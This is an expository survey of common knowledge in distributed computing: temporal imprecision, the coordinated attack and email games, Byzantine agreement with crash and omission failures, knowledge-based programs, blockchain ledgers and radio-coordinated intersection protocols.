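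When a fact is common knowledge in a group, every member knows that it is, so a new fact has to become common knowledge for all of them at the same instant. Real systems cannot achieve this because small uncertainties about when processors start and how long messages take create what Halpern and Moses call temporal imprecision. In a system with temporal imprecision, one processor's history could always be running very slightly late without any processor detecting it. They prove (Theorem 8) that in such a system, a fact is common knowledge at time t if and only if it was common knowledge at time 0. The proof shifts one history after another by tiny amounts until it reaches the start of the run.

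Strictly speaking, then, nothing new ever becomes common knowledge in practice, even among people. The muddy children do not take in their father's words at exactly the same instant, so they never have common knowledge of what he said. Agreement seemed to require common knowledge, yet databases commit transactions and people agree on things.

### Acting as if a fact were common knowledge

One solution is to model time less finely. Fagin and colleagues suppose that each muddy child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to hear and process what someone says. A child who sees k muddy faces can still correctly answer "no" to the first k questions and "yes" after that. A simpler model in which everyone hears everything at once is good enough for this purpose, unless the children have to answer at exactly the same instant.

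Halpern and Moses offer a test, internal knowledge consistency, for when such a simplification is safe. The agents' beliefs may be false, as long as no agent ever observes anything that contradicts them. The test requires a smaller set of runs in which all the beliefs are true. At every point of the full system, each agent must be in a local state that it also has at some point in the smaller set.

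For example, suppose R2 treats the message as common knowledge as soon as it sends it, and D2 does so when the message arrives. R2 may be wrong for up to a second. But neither processor can tell the actual run from one in which the message arrived immediately, so their beliefs pass the test. They would fail it if D2 replied with the exact time of arrival.

Beliefs that pass the test can still cause harm, because the test guarantees only that the processors themselves will not detect an error. Halpern and Moses compare the one second during which R2 may be wrong to the "window of vulnerability" in a distributed database, which arises because its sites commit the same transaction at slightly different times. A customer who queried two branches of a bank during that window might see the same money in two accounts.

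### Weaker kinds of common knowledge

Another way out is to accept something less than simultaneity. Common knowledge was the weakest solution of C = E(φ and C). Halpern and Moses replace E, "everyone knows", with something easier to achieve and again take the weakest solution:

| State of knowledge | What replaces "everyone knows φ" | What can produce it | What agents can then do |
|---|---|---|---|
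| ε-common knowledge | Within some interval of length ε around now, each agent knows φ at some moment | A broadcast that reaches everyone within ε of each other | Act at most ε apart |
| Timestamped common knowledge | Each agent knows φ when its own clock reads T | A dated message, with known limits on delays and clock differences | Act at the same reading of their own clocks |
| Eventual common knowledge | Each agent knows φ at some time in the run | A broadcast that reaches everyone, however late | All act sooner or later |

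If messengers always arrive within an hour and attacks up to an hour apart still succeed, the problem is easy. A sends the order and attacks immediately, and B attacks on receiving it. If the messengers always arrive but may take any length of time, the same plan guarantees only that B will attack eventually. Halpern and Moses prove that messages with no limit on delivery time cannot produce ε-common knowledge.

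Timestamped common knowledge seems the closest to what engineers use. Suppose R2's and D2's clocks differ by at most δ and messages take at most ε to arrive. If R2 sends a message when its clock reads t, it can write in the message that it was sent at t and will have arrived by T = t + ε + δ on both clocks. When either clock reads T, its owner knows that R2 sent the message. The "clock" can also be a count of rounds, so that T is, for example, the end of phase 3. If the clocks always agree exactly, timestamped common knowledge is ordinary common knowledge at time T.

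None of these variants helps the original generals. If a fact would never become ε-common or eventual common knowledge in a run without messages, unreliable messengers cannot make it so. Timestamped common knowledge fails as well, because it implies eventual common knowledge whenever every clock is sure to reach T. So the generals cannot even guarantee that if one attacks, the other will eventually attack.

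A failure to communicate can become ε-common knowledge. Halpern and Moses give the processors R2 and D2 perfectly synchronized clocks and a two-way link that may lose messages. Each sends "OK" at every tick as long as it has received all the "OK"s it should have by then. If an "OK" is lost, the processor that expected it stops sending, and by the next tick the other knows that something went wrong.

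The weaker variants also require care with facts that change. Suppose everyone has a clock and ε is one minute. At noon, "it is before noon" and its opposite both satisfy ε-common knowledge's version of "everyone knows", because everyone knows the first at 11:59:30 and the second at 12:00:30. This cannot happen with facts that stay true once they become true, such as "R2 sent the message", provided the agents remember their complete histories.

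### When high probability is enough

Real generals might accept a small risk. If A sends five messengers and each independently has a one in ten chance of getting lost, the chance that none arrives is one in 100,000. A can then attack without waiting for an answer, and B can attack if any messenger arrives. Halpern and Moses mention that such protocols are straightforward when messages are likely enough to arrive.

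Yet players who are willing to take risks can still fail to coordinate, even after exchanging many messages. The economist Ariel Rubinstein showed this in *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), using a game in which computers confirm each other's emails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version in which two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. With probability 0.51 the right choice is A, and each gets 2 if both choose it. Otherwise the right choice is B, and each gets 2 if both choose it, while anyone who chooses A gets nothing. A player who chooses B when the other chooses A loses 4.

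Only Lizzi learns which choice is right. If it is B, her computer emails Joanna's, which automatically confirms, and the computers keep confirming each other's messages until one gets lost. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, so that the computers send 100 messages on average. Each player can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

If Joanna's computer has received nothing, she is about 99% sure that A is right and chooses A. Suppose Lizzi knows that B is right, but her computer has sent one message and received no confirmation. Either her message got lost (probability 1%), or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99%). The first is slightly more likely, and in that case Joanna will choose A. Choosing B would therefore give Lizzi about −1 on average at best, while A gives her zero, so she chooses A. Joanna can reason in the same way if her computer has sent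 one confirmation and received nothing more, because Lizzi's computer has then more likely than not received no confirmation. The same argument applies after each further message, so both players choose A however many messages have arrived. They each get 1.02 on average, although they could each get 2 if the right choice were common knowledge.

The confirmations cause the problem. If Lizzi's computer could send only one message and Joanna's could not reply, Lizzi would be 99% sure that it had arrived. She could choose B, Joanna could choose B on receiving the message, and neither would have a reason to choose differently. With endless confirmations, a player's last message is always more likely than not to have been lost.

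Later work supports this emphasis on how the players communicate. *Faulty Communication* extends the negative result to more realistic message timing and to groups of more than two who meet publicly but never all together. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* has a mediator inform both players in the same way, and finds that they can coordinate if messages rarely fail. If messages fail independently and the payoffs are Lizzi and Joanna's, a player who gets the mediator's message that B is right should choose B if the message to the other player fails less than a third of the time.

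Common p-belief, from Monderer and Samet's *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989), explains the difference. An event is p-evident if, whenever it happens, everyone gives it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has happened that leads everyone to give the fact a probability of at least p. This is the induction rule with "knows" weakened to "gives a probability of at least p".

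With the mediator and a 1% failure rate, the event "both players have received the message" is 0.99-evident. In the email game, by contrast, the event "both computers have sent at least ten messages" is not p-evident for any p of one half or more, because if Lizzi's computer has sent exactly ten, she thinks it more likely that Joanna's has sent only nine. The same is true of any other number, so the fact that B is right never becomes common p-belief for any such p. The players would need common p-belief with p of at least two thirds for B to be worth the risk.

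Monderer and Samet showed that if p is close enough to one, any equilibrium the players could play if the game were common knowledge is still approximately an equilibrium when the game is only common p-belief. High probability can therefore replace certainty, but a long chain of confirmations does not necessarily produce common p-belief with a high p.

### A definition that does not require simultaneity

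*Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) argues that the definition of common knowledge should never have required simultaneity. The paper defines it by what each agent knows when a particular event happens to that agent, rather than by what everyone knows at the same moment. If Alice sends Bob a message, its content is common knowledge between them if Alice knows when she sends it that Bob will know when he receives it that Alice knew the content when she sent it, and so on without end.

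The precise definition starts with an event for each agent, such as sending or receiving the message, that the agent notices when it happens. It then replaces "everyone knows φ" with "each agent's event happens at some time in this run, and whenever it does, that agent knows φ". This kind of common knowledge is the endless repetition of that condition. It is the same as the usual kind if what the agents know never changes.

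The new definition replaces simultaneity with co-occurrence, which means that in every run either all the chosen events happen or none do. If sending a message implies φ, then sending and receiving it make φ common knowledge in the new sense if and only if the message is certain to arrive. R2 and D2 therefore have common knowledge that R2 sent the message, even though its delay is uncertain and it has no timestamp. The same holds for a message sent by a carrier pigeon that takes either seven or eight hours to arrive.

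Gonczarowski and Moses also give the generals a more reliable messenger. Around noon, one general learns whether conditions will be right for an attack at sundown. Each army needs at least an hour to prepare. The messenger is certain to arrive but takes between one and two hours, and the generals have no accurate clocks. Common knowledge in the new sense arises before sundown, although common knowledge in the usual sense does not, so the first general can start preparing when sending the message and the second when receiving it.

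Gonczarowski and Moses admit that we hardly need a new definition to see that this plan works. Their stronger argument is a theorem about a family of such games, with different delays and different ways of learning about the conditions. If a failed attack carries an infinite penalty, the generals do best by attacking exactly when they have the new kind of common knowledge that conditions are right and that both will act in time. In one of these games, the first general has to start attacking by period 49, but the message to the second takes at least 50 periods, so the first general attacks before the second has heard anything. The attack still succeeds. Gonczarowski and Moses also derive a version of Aumann's theorem on agreeing to disagree for messages with uncertain delays.

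The new definition does not help if messages can get lost, because sending and receiving then no longer co-occur. Gonczarowski and Moses think this is correct, since the email game shows that players in that position lose the benefits of common knowledge.

It also allows two agents to have common knowledge that they disagree about something that changes. Suppose Alice writes to Bob on a rainy Monday and he gets the letter on a sunny Tuesday. Alice as she writes and Bob as he reads can have common knowledge that she is certain it is raining today and he is certain it is not. Gonczarowski and Moses therefore restrict their version of Aumann's theorem to facts that do not change during a run, such as whether it rained on that particular Monday.

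## Agreement among processors that may fail

The generals could not agree because their messengers might not arrive. If messages between working processors always arrive on time, the working processors can agree even though others may break down, and even if they all have to act at the same moment. How soon they can act depends on what they know about each other's failures.

In simultaneous Byzantine agreement, n processors must decide on a common value even though up to t of them may be faulty. Each processor starts with a preference, such as 0 or 1. The processors share a clock and work in rounds. In each round, every processor sends messages to the others and receives the messages they sent it in that round. No processor may decide twice. If a nonfaulty processor decides on a value, all the other nonfaulty processors must decide on it in the same round. The value must also be one that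 some processor started with, which rules out a protocol that always decides 0. Possible uses include the fair release of stock market information and the coordination of the actuators that control an aircraft (van der Meyden, 2025, *Optimal Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement, Common Knowledge and Limited Information Exchange*).

The name comes from a story about generals, some of whom are traitors and may lie. The failures in this section are milder. A processor that crashes works correctly until it stops for good, though in its last round it may send only some of its messages. With sending omissions, a faulty processor may omit any of its messages at any time, but otherwise works normally. With general omissions, it may also fail to receive messages.

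### Why knowing every preference is not enough

Suppose processors A, B and C all start with 0, at most one of them may crash, and none does. After round 1, each knows that everyone started with 0. Deciding 0 at this point looks safe, but van der Meyden, in *Simultaneous Byzantine Agreement*, a set of lecture slides, shows that it is not. Consider four runs:

1. Everyone starts with 0 and nobody crashes. This is the actual run.
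2. Everyone starts with 0, but B crashes in round 1 after sending its preference to A and not to C. A cannot tell this from run 1.
3. B starts with 1 and crashes in the same way. C, which heard nothing from B, cannot tell this from run 2.
4. B starts with 1 and nobody crashes. A cannot tell this from run 3.

If A decides 0 in run 1, it also decides 0 in run 2, and C must then do the same. C therefore also decides 0 in run 3, so A must too, which means A also decides 0 in run 4. Similar steps change A's preference and then C's, and lead to a run in which everyone starts with 1 and nobody crashes. Deciding 0 there would break the rules, so the processors must wait for another round.

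### Common belief among the nonfaulty

The three processors need something close to common knowledge. But the group that has to agree consists of the nonfaulty processors, and a processor may not know whether it belongs to that group, since it may be failing to send messages without noticing. So we say that processor i believes φ if it knows that φ holds unless i itself is faulty:

Kᵢ(i is nonfaulty ⇒ φ)

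A fact is common belief among the nonfaulty processors if they all believe it, they all believe that they all believe it, and so on. In the graph of points, we can follow a processor's line only between points where that processor is nonfaulty, as we did with A and C. A processor that discovers it is faulty believes everything in this sense, even contradictions. But if at least one processor is nonfaulty, whatever is common belief among the nonfaulty processors is true.

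The processors need common belief for the same reason that the generals needed common knowledge. Whenever the nonfaulty ones decide 0, it is common belief among them that they are all doing so, and therefore that some processor started with 0. Common belief is also sufficient, which suggests the following program:

*Wait until, for some value v, you believe that it is common belief among the nonfaulty processors that some processor started with v. Then decide on the lowest such v, and do nothing more.*

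*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Byzantine Environment* (Dwork and Moses, 1986) analysed crash failures in this way, and *Programming Simultaneous Actions Using Common Knowledge* (Moses and Tuttle, 1987) extended the approach to omissions. Van der Meyden proves that the program is correct whatever information the processors exchange. When one nonfaulty processor passes the test, all of them pass it for the same values, so they choose the same v at the same time.

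### Implementing a program that tests for knowledge

A program like this one, which tests what an agent knows or believes, is a knowledge-based program. No processor can run it directly, because a processor's local state contains messages and clock readings, not whether a fact is common belief. The designer has to find an ordinary protocol that has the same effect but chooses actions based only on the local state.

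The right protocol depends on the system. The muddy children also follow a knowledge-based program, in which each child says "yes" if they know they are muddy and "no" otherwise. Suppose their father had sent his announcement in letters that were sure to arrive but could take any length of time. If two or more children were muddy, nobody following the program would ever say "yes", because a child who heard another say "no" could never be sure that the other's letter had arrived.

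There is also a circularity, because whether a test for knowledge succeeds depends on which runs are possible, and that depends on the protocol. In *Optimal Eventual Byzantine Agreement Protocols with Omission Failures*, Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2023) use the standard solution, which is to generate all the runs of a candidate protocol and evaluate the program's tests in that set. The protocol implements the program if it chooses the same action as the program in every local state that occurs.

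Like the equation for common knowledge, this condition may have more than one solution. It may also have none. Suppose an agent decides at noon whether to switch on a lamp that nobody else can touch, and its program is "switch it on if you know that it will be off all afternoon". If a protocol leaves the lamp off, the agent knows that it will be off, so the program requires the agent to switch it on. If a protocol switches the lamp on, the agent doesn't know that it will be off, so the program requires the agent to leave it off. No protocol therefore implements this program. The program "switch it on if you know that it will be on all afternoon" has two implementations, one that always switches the lamp on and one that never does.

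Both of these programs refer to the future. If a program's tests concern only the past and present, and the processors always know what round it is, the designer can build an implementation one round at a time. The initial states determine the results of the tests at time 0, and so the first actions. Those actions determine which states are possible at time 1, and so on. The agreement program meets both conditions, and according to van der Meyden's slides, it has exactly one implementation for crashes and for both kinds of omission if the processors share all their information.

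### How visible crashes speed up a decision

Suppose there are four processors, at most two may crash, and in every round each processor sends everything it knows to all the others. If nobody crashes, the processors can decide as soon as the messages of round 3 have arrived. If two crashes are detected in round 1, the remaining processors can decide as soon as the messages of round 2 have arrived.

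The explanation involves clean rounds, meaning rounds in which the nonfaulty processors could not discover any new crash, even by pooling what they know. In a clean round, everything that any surviving processor knew about the starting preferences reaches all the others, so from then on they all know the same things about those preferences. They can safely decide once it is common knowledge that a clean round has occurred.

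With at most two crashes, at least one of the first three rounds must be clean, so the processors can always decide after round 3. Two rounds are not enough in general. D might crash in round 1 after sending its preference only to B, and B might crash in round 2 after passing it on only to A, so that A knows D's preference but C does not. Even a run without crashes is connected to cases like this by a chain of runs like the one with three processors.

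If two crashes are discovered in round 1, however, no more can happen. Round 2 must then be clean, and after it the two survivors have common knowledge that it was. Two crashes in the same round cause less delay than the worst pattern, which is one hidden crash per round.

The exact time of the decision is after round

T + 1 − W,

where T is the smaller of t and n − 2, and W measures the waste. To find W, take each time m from 0 onward, count the crashes that the nonfaulty processors could establish by then if they pooled their knowledge, and subtract m. W is the largest result. It is never negative, because the result at time 0 is zero. With n = 4 and t = 2, T is 2, and the formula gives:

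| Crashes that come to light | W | Decision after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | round 3 |
| One in round 1 | 0 | round 3 |
| One in round 1 and one in round 2 | 0 | round 3 |
| Two in round 2 | 0 | round 3 |
| Two in round 1 | 1 | round 2 |

The effect is larger in larger systems. With 20 processors and t = 10, a run without crashes takes 11 rounds. Four visible crashes in round 1 reduce this to eight rounds, and ten reduce it to two. The n − 2 in the formula matters only if all, or all but one, of the processors may crash. After n − 1 rounds, either there has been a clean round or at most one processor is left and no disagreement is possible.

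Before this work, according to Moses and Tuttle, protocols for such problems did not adapt to the failures that actually happened and always took as long as in the worst case. Dwork and Moses also found that a different simultaneous decision, which they call bivalent agreement, never takes more than two rounds. The outcome doesn't have to be anyone's preference, but at least one run must end in 0 and at least one in 1.

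Deciding early relies heavily on the limit t. The survivors "know" that no third crash will occur only because the designer left out every run with three crashes. If a third processor can crash, the survivors may decide too soon and disagree.

### The cost of sharing everything

In a full-information protocol, every processor sends its complete local state to all the others in every round. No other protocol can reach simultaneous agreement sooner, because processors using this one learn each fact about the starting preferences at least as early as they would under any other, given the same preferences and failures.

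The messages quickly become enormous if processors send their complete states. Each state contains the previous states of all n processors, so it grows n-fold in every round. With 20 processors that each start with a single bit, a state after 11 rounds would be about 26 terabytes. Almost all of this is repetition. A processor can convey the same knowledge by sending a diagram that shows the starting preferences it knows and, for each round, which messages it knows did or did not arrive. With 20 processors and 11 rounds, the diagram has at most 4,400 entries.

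A processor still has to work out from the diagram whether the common belief holds. Fast algorithms exist for crashes and sending omissions. For general omissions, Moses and Tuttle prove that the problem is NP-hard, so no fast algorithm exists unless P = NP. The same limit applies to any protocol that always decides as early as possible, since it has to detect the common belief as soon as it arises. Logical omniscience is a practical problem here, because a processor may "know" that it can decide but be unable to work this out in time.

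The difficulty is in identifying the faulty processors. If a message from A to B doesn't arrive, A may have failed to send it or B may have failed to receive it. A set of faulty processors can explain what happened only if it includes the sender or the intended receiver of every missing message. Finding the smallest such set is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. When Moses and Tuttle assume that the intended receiver can tell which of the two was at fault, efficient protocols become possible again.

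Their results also apply to other simultaneous actions. In the distributed firing squad problem, some processors may receive a "start" signal at unpredictable times, and all the nonfaulty processors must then "fire" together. In the knowledge-based program, each processor keeps sending everything it knows until it is common knowledge that some processor received a signal, and then fires. In some runs, the processors fire only one round after the first signal.

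### Agreeing at different times with shorter messages

In eventual Byzantine agreement, the nonfaulty processors must decide on the same value but may do so in different rounds. This version has no single best protocol. One protocol can let every processor that prefers 0 decide 0 immediately, and another can do the same for 1. No protocol can do both, since processors with different preferences would then decide on different values.

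We therefore distinguish two standards. An *optimum* protocol decides at least as early as every other protocol in every run. A protocol is *optimal* if no other protocol decides at least as early in every run and earlier in some. Eventual agreement has optimal protocols but no optimum one.

With sending omissions, a protocol that favours 0 can violate agreement if processors decide 0 as soon as they hear that anyone prefers 0. Suppose A is faulty, prefers 0 and stays silent at first, while B and C prefer 1. B must eventually decide 1, because for all it knows everyone prefers 1. If A tells only C its preference just before B decides, C decides 0 while B decides 1.

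Alpturer and colleagues avoid this by having processors respond only to fresh decisions:

1. If you have already decided, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, if you prefer 0 or know that some processor has just decided 0, decide 0.
3. Otherwise, if you know that no processor is deciding 0 in this round, decide 1.
4. Otherwise, wait.

C now ignores A's late message, because A decided 0 in round 1. News of a 0 can spread only through a chain in which a different processor decides 0 in each round. Once a nonfaulty processor joins the chain, every processor hears of its decision. Only faulty processors can keep the chain hidden, and there are at most t of them. A processor that has heard of no decision of 0 by the end of round t + 1 can therefore decide 1. For crash failures, Castañeda, Gonczarowski and Moses (2014), in *Unbeatable Consensus*, had already used essentially the same program to derive practical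 protocols.

The program can run with very short messages. In what Alpturer and colleagues call the minimal exchange, a processor sends one bit to everyone when it decides and otherwise sends nothing. In the basic exchange, a processor that prefers 1 also announces this in every round until it decides, which often allows an earlier decision. A hidden chain that continues after round m already includes m processors, none of which would still be announcing a preference for 1. So if more than n − m processors announce that preference in round m, no hidden chain exists and deciding 1 is safe.

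The table compares these exchanges with full information. The bit counts for the basic and full exchanges leave out constant factors, and full information uses the compact diagram.

| | Minimal | Basic | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total bits | n² | n²t | n⁴t² |
| Total bits for n = 20, t = 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 16 million |
| Rounds of messages, no failures, someone prefers 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
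| Rounds of messages, no failures, everyone prefers 1 | t + 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rounds of messages, n = 20, ten processors always silent, everyone prefers 1 | 11 | 11 | 2 |

When nothing fails, full information has no advantage over the basic exchange, and if all combinations of preferences are equally likely, the basic exchange does better than the minimal one in only one of 2ⁿ runs. Full information is useful in cases like the last row, where each of the ten working processors knows after one round which ten are faulty. After two rounds, this is common knowledge, and since t = 10, no others can be faulty. With the shorter messages, the processors don't keep track of which ones are faulty, so they have to wait until no hidden chain is possible.

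To be optimal with full information, the program must also test whether it is common knowledge which t processors are faulty. Alpturer and colleagues implement this extended program in polynomial time, solving a problem that had been open for more than 20 years. They also conjecture that the basic exchange is not much worse than full information even with failures. The example with ten silent processors is a clear exception, so the choice between them depends on how often many processors fail at once.

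### When a faulty processor decides too early

When messages carry full information, the program for simultaneous agreement gives an optimum protocol. Van der Meyden asks whether this is still true when messages contain less, comparing only protocols that exchange the same kind of information. The program still gives an optimum protocol if messages reveal neither whether a processor has decided nor what it has decided, provided that failures do not corrupt a processor's record of its own decisions. If messages reveal only that a processor has decided, the protocol is still optimal but may not be optimum.

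The counterexample has four processors, up to three of which may have sending omissions. Each message lists any preferences the sender has just learned about and the processors it knows to be faulty. After deciding, a processor sends only empty messages, which show that it is still running. Processors also send messages to themselves. In round 1, A, B and C all fail to send their messages to A, and there are no other failures in any round. D is therefore the only nonfaulty processor, but only A has detected any failures.

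A now knows that it is faulty. It therefore believes everything, including that the condition for deciding is met, so under the program it decides at once. From then on A sends only empty messages, and to D the run looks just like one without failures, in which no processor can decide before the end of round 3.

Suppose instead that a processor decides early only if it finds that it is the sole nonfaulty one, and otherwise waits until after round 4. Under this rule, A reports in round 2 that A, B and C are faulty. D learns that it is the only nonfaulty processor and can decide after round 2. The rule does not improve on the program in every respect, because A decides later and the comparison includes the decisions of faulty processors. But only D's decision matters, because the other processors are faulty.

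A better program might have A consider whether waiting would help the others. Such a program would have to refer to the future and, like the programs for the lamp, might not have exactly one implementation. Van der Meyden leaves this problem open. The counterexample does not apply to a stricter version of the agreement problem, in which a faulty processor that decides must agree with the nonfaulty ones, because A could not then decide before D.

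Finding an implementation by hand requires a new proof for each kind of message and failure. *Model Checking and Synthesis for Optimal Use of Knowledge in Consensus Protocols* (Alpturer, Huang and van der Meyden, 2025) automates the search, continuing work that includes *Symbolic Synthesis of Knowledge-based Program Implementations with Synchronous Semantics* (2013). The designer supplies the knowledge-based program, the contents of the messages and the possible failures, and the software derives a protocol. Most other methods for generating protocols start from a description of what should happen over time and don't guarantee that the processors will decide as early as possible. The 2025 paper uses MCK, a tool for checking what agents know in a system, and reports that no other such tool can derive implementations of knowledge-based programs.

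### What the users of a blockchain know

All these protocols assume a fixed list of processors. A blockchain such as Bitcoin's has to produce agreement even though users can join or leave at any time and some may break the rules. Each user has a copy of a ledger, a list of transactions. The copies may differ, and the most recent entries may still change. If a contract appears in Alice's copy, what does she know about Bob's?

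Halpern and Pass (2017), in *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of the Blockchain Protocol*, start from two properties. Here, an "honest" user means one who has followed the protocol since joining, and the "settled part" of a ledger means everything except its last T transactions.

- **T-consistency.** Whatever is in the settled part of one honest user's ledger is in every honest user's ledger from then on.
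- **Δ-weak growth.** Within time Δ, every honest user's ledger is at least as long as any honest user's ledger is now.

Suppose T is six and Δ is one hour. At noon, the contract is in the settled part of Alice's ledger. By consistency, it is also in Bob's ledger, but it may be among his last six transactions, and then he cannot be sure it will stay there. By one o'clock, Bob's ledger is at least as long as Alice's was at noon, so the contract is in the settled part of his ledger too. Without growth, Bob's ledger might never become long enough, and he might never know that Alice has the contract.

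The two properties together give the honest users a variant of Halpern and Moses's ε-common knowledge. Within Δ and from then on, every honest user knows that the contract is in the settled part of their own ledger, knows that within Δ and from then on every honest user knows this, and so on. The phrase "from then on" covers people who join later. As with faulty processors, a user may be unsure whether a fault has made them break the protocol, so "knows" here means "knows, if honest".

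Halpern and Pass note that no known blockchain protocol guarantees both properties. Bitcoin's protocol provides them with high probability if, roughly, most participants are honest and the mining difficulty suits the network's delays. An honest user could receive evidence that the current run is one of the rare bad ones. The probabilistic version of their result therefore describes what users know assuming that the run is a good one.

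This is enough for some contracts. Suppose Alice and Bob want to sign a contract once a certain payment is in the settled part of a judge's ledger. Both benefit if they sign within two hours (2Δ) of that moment. Anyone who signs alone, or without the payment, suffers an infinite loss. Each can safely plan to sign when the payment is settled in their own ledger, because it will be settled in the other's within an hour. Their signatures are then at most an hour apart and within the time allowed.

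Consistency and growth are not enough if the signatures themselves have to appear on the judge's ledger by a deadline. They don't guarantee that anyone can add to the ledger, so Alice and Bob could both sign in time and still miss the deadline. The protocol also needs liveness, a guarantee that whatever an honest user submits will appear within a fixed time. If the deadline is set as a number of blocks after the payment, the protocol also has to limit how fast the ledger can grow, because a burst of other transactions could use up those blocks before the signatures appear.

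## Vehicles crossing an intersection without traffic lights

Cars at an intersection only have to avoid conflicting moves, whereas the processors had to agree on a value. But the set of cars is not fixed, and each car learns about its surroundings from sensors as well as messages. In *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Intersection Protocols*, Alpturer, Halpern and van der Meyden (2024) design protocols that let cars with radios decide among themselves which ones go.

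### The model

An intersection has incoming and outgoing lanes, and cars queue in each incoming lane. A move is a pair of an incoming and an outgoing lane. Two moves are compatible if cars can make them in the same round. For example, suppose a side road joins a main road from the south, people drive on the right, and each road has one lane in each direction. "West" is the car at the front of the lane from the west, and so on:

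| Move | Compatible with |
|---|---|
| West straight on | East straight on |
| West right | East straight on, South left, South right |
| East straight on | West straight on, West right, South right |
| East left | South right |
| South left | West right |
| South right | West right, East straight on, East left |

In each round, the cars at the front of their queues decide whether to go or wait. The queues then move up, and at most one new car joins each lane. Each car then reads its sensors, which show its lane, whether it is at the front, and where it wants to go, which the model also treats as an input. Finally, the cars can broadcast over a limited range. The cars at the front can always reach each other, so a car that has just moved up can announce its move before the next decision.

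An adversary chooses when each car arrives, where it is going and which transmitters fail, either for good or for single broadcasts. Receivers always work. Whatever the adversary chooses, a protocol has to meet three requirements:

- **Validity.** A car goes only if it is at the front of its queue.
- **Safety.** Cars that go in the same round make compatible moves.
- **Liveness.** Every car that reaches the front eventually goes.

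The results are theorems about this model, not findings from road trials. In the model, all cars share the same rounds, a crossing takes exactly one round, no car breaks down, and every car follows the protocol. Alpturer and colleagues leave drivers who cheat to later work. Other research is somewhat less general but closer to real traffic. For *Virtual Traffic Lights* (2018), Zhang, Schmutz and colleagues built a radio-based prototype and reported preliminary field tests. *Decentralized Opinion-Integrated Decision making at Unsignalized Intersections via Signed Networks* (2026) simulates cars that have speeds and accelerations and cross without a coordinator or a preassigned order. *Distributed Platoon Control for Safe and Smooth Crossing at an Unsignalized Intersection* (2026) proves that a line of vehicles on a closed path with one crossing settles into a safe pattern if it starts close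 enough to that pattern, and tests the method on 21 simulated vehicles.

### From a policy to a protocol

The design starts with a policy, written as if someone could see the whole intersection. Given all the arrivals and failures so far, the policy lists the moves that are permitted in the next round. It must never permit two conflicting moves at once. An ordinary traffic light is such a policy. At the T-junction it could have three phases of one round each:

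1. West straight on and East straight on
2. West right and South left
3. East left and South right

Every car then gets the same knowledge-based program:

*If you know that you are at the front and that your move is permitted, go. Otherwise wait.*

The last step is to find an ordinary protocol that implements the program. For the traffic light this is easy, because a car with a clock can work out the current phase and check whether that phase includes its move. As with simultaneous agreement, the program has exactly one implementation if the cars always know what round it is.

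Crossing is safe because a car goes only when it knows its move is permitted, and only truths can be known. If two cars go, both moves are therefore permitted, and the policy never permits conflicting moves. This holds however many broadcasts are lost, since a car that lacks information waits.

Liveness also requires that the policy permit every move again and again, and that each car know when its own move is permitted. A traffic light meets both conditions if the cars share a clock. Alpturer and colleagues also describe a policy that gives green phases only to lanes with an ambulance while one is waiting. If the cars at the front might not hear about the ambulance, they might not know whether they are permitted to go.

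Even a designer who never thinks about knowledge ends up with a test like this one. Moses (2016) proves in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action* that if a condition must hold whenever an agent acts, and the agent's local state determines whether it acts, the agent must know that the condition holds when it acts. Otherwise the agent could be in the same local state when the condition was false, and it would act then too. In one of his examples, a cash machine may pay only customers who have enough money in their accounts. When it loses its connection to the bank, it has to turn Alice away even though she has enough. For intersections, Alpturer and colleagues prove that every valid and safe protocol implements the program above for some policy without conflicts. That policy permits whatever moves the protocol would make.

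### Going against the light

A traffic light wastes time. Suppose it is in phase 1 and three cars are waiting. The East car is going straight on, and the West and South cars are both turning right. Only the East car can go, while the West car has to wait for phase 2 and the South car for phase 3, although all three moves are compatible.

Alpturer and colleagues therefore let a car go against the light if it knows that this is safe, but two cars might both decide to do so. If only East and South are waiting and both want to turn left, each could go if the other stayed. The rule "go if you know that no conflicting car is going" does not determine which of them goes, so it has two implementations, one in which East goes and one in which South goes.

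A similar rule can have no implementation at all, like one of the lamp programs. In an example from *The complexity of approximations for epistemic synthesis (extended abstract)* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2016), Alice and Bob are going to a picnic and cannot contact each other. Each will bring cheese if they know there will be wine, and otherwise will bring wine. If either is going to bring wine, both should bring cheese, but then there would be no wine, so both should bring wine. Huang and van der Meyden propose working out such conditions in a fixed order. If Alice's choice is worked out first, she cannot know that Bob will bring wine, so she brings it. Bob then knows there will be wine and brings cheese.

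The cars use a priority order in much the same way. One lane has priority in each round, the other lanes follow in a fixed cycle, and the starting lane changes over time. A car may go against the light if it knows that its move is compatible with the moves of

- every car that is going with the light's permission, and
- every car that is going against the light from a lane ahead of it in the order.

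Any two cars that go are then compatible. If the light permits both moves, they cannot conflict. If it permits only one, the car without permission has checked for the other. If it permits neither, the car later in the order has checked for the earlier one.

In the example, East, West and South now all go in the first round. No car ever crosses later than it would under the plain light. The light's phases do not depend on which cars have already gone, so reaching the front sooner never delays a car.

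### One round with three cars

The light can also be removed altogether, by starting from a policy that permits nothing and leaving only the priority order. Every car at the front broadcasts its lane and its exit, and nothing else. It then goes through the lanes ahead of it in the order and lists the moves it has to allow for:

1. If it has heard from a lane, it adds the announced move, unless that conflicts with a move already on the list. A car with such a conflict will wait.
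2. If it has heard nothing from a lane, it adds every move from that lane that does not conflict with the list. There may be a car there whose broadcast failed.

A vehicle goes if its move is compatible with everything on the list. Alpturer and colleagues prove that this protocol implements their program when transmitters may fail.

Suppose the order in this round is East, West, South, and the three cars want to make the same moves as before. The table shows what happens if everyone hears everything, and what happens if West's broadcast is lost:

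| Car and move | Allows for, all heard | Decision | Allows for, West's broadcast lost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East straight on | nothing | go | nothing | go |
| West right | East straight on | go | East straight on | go |
| South right | East straight on, West right | go | East straight on, West straight on, West right | wait |

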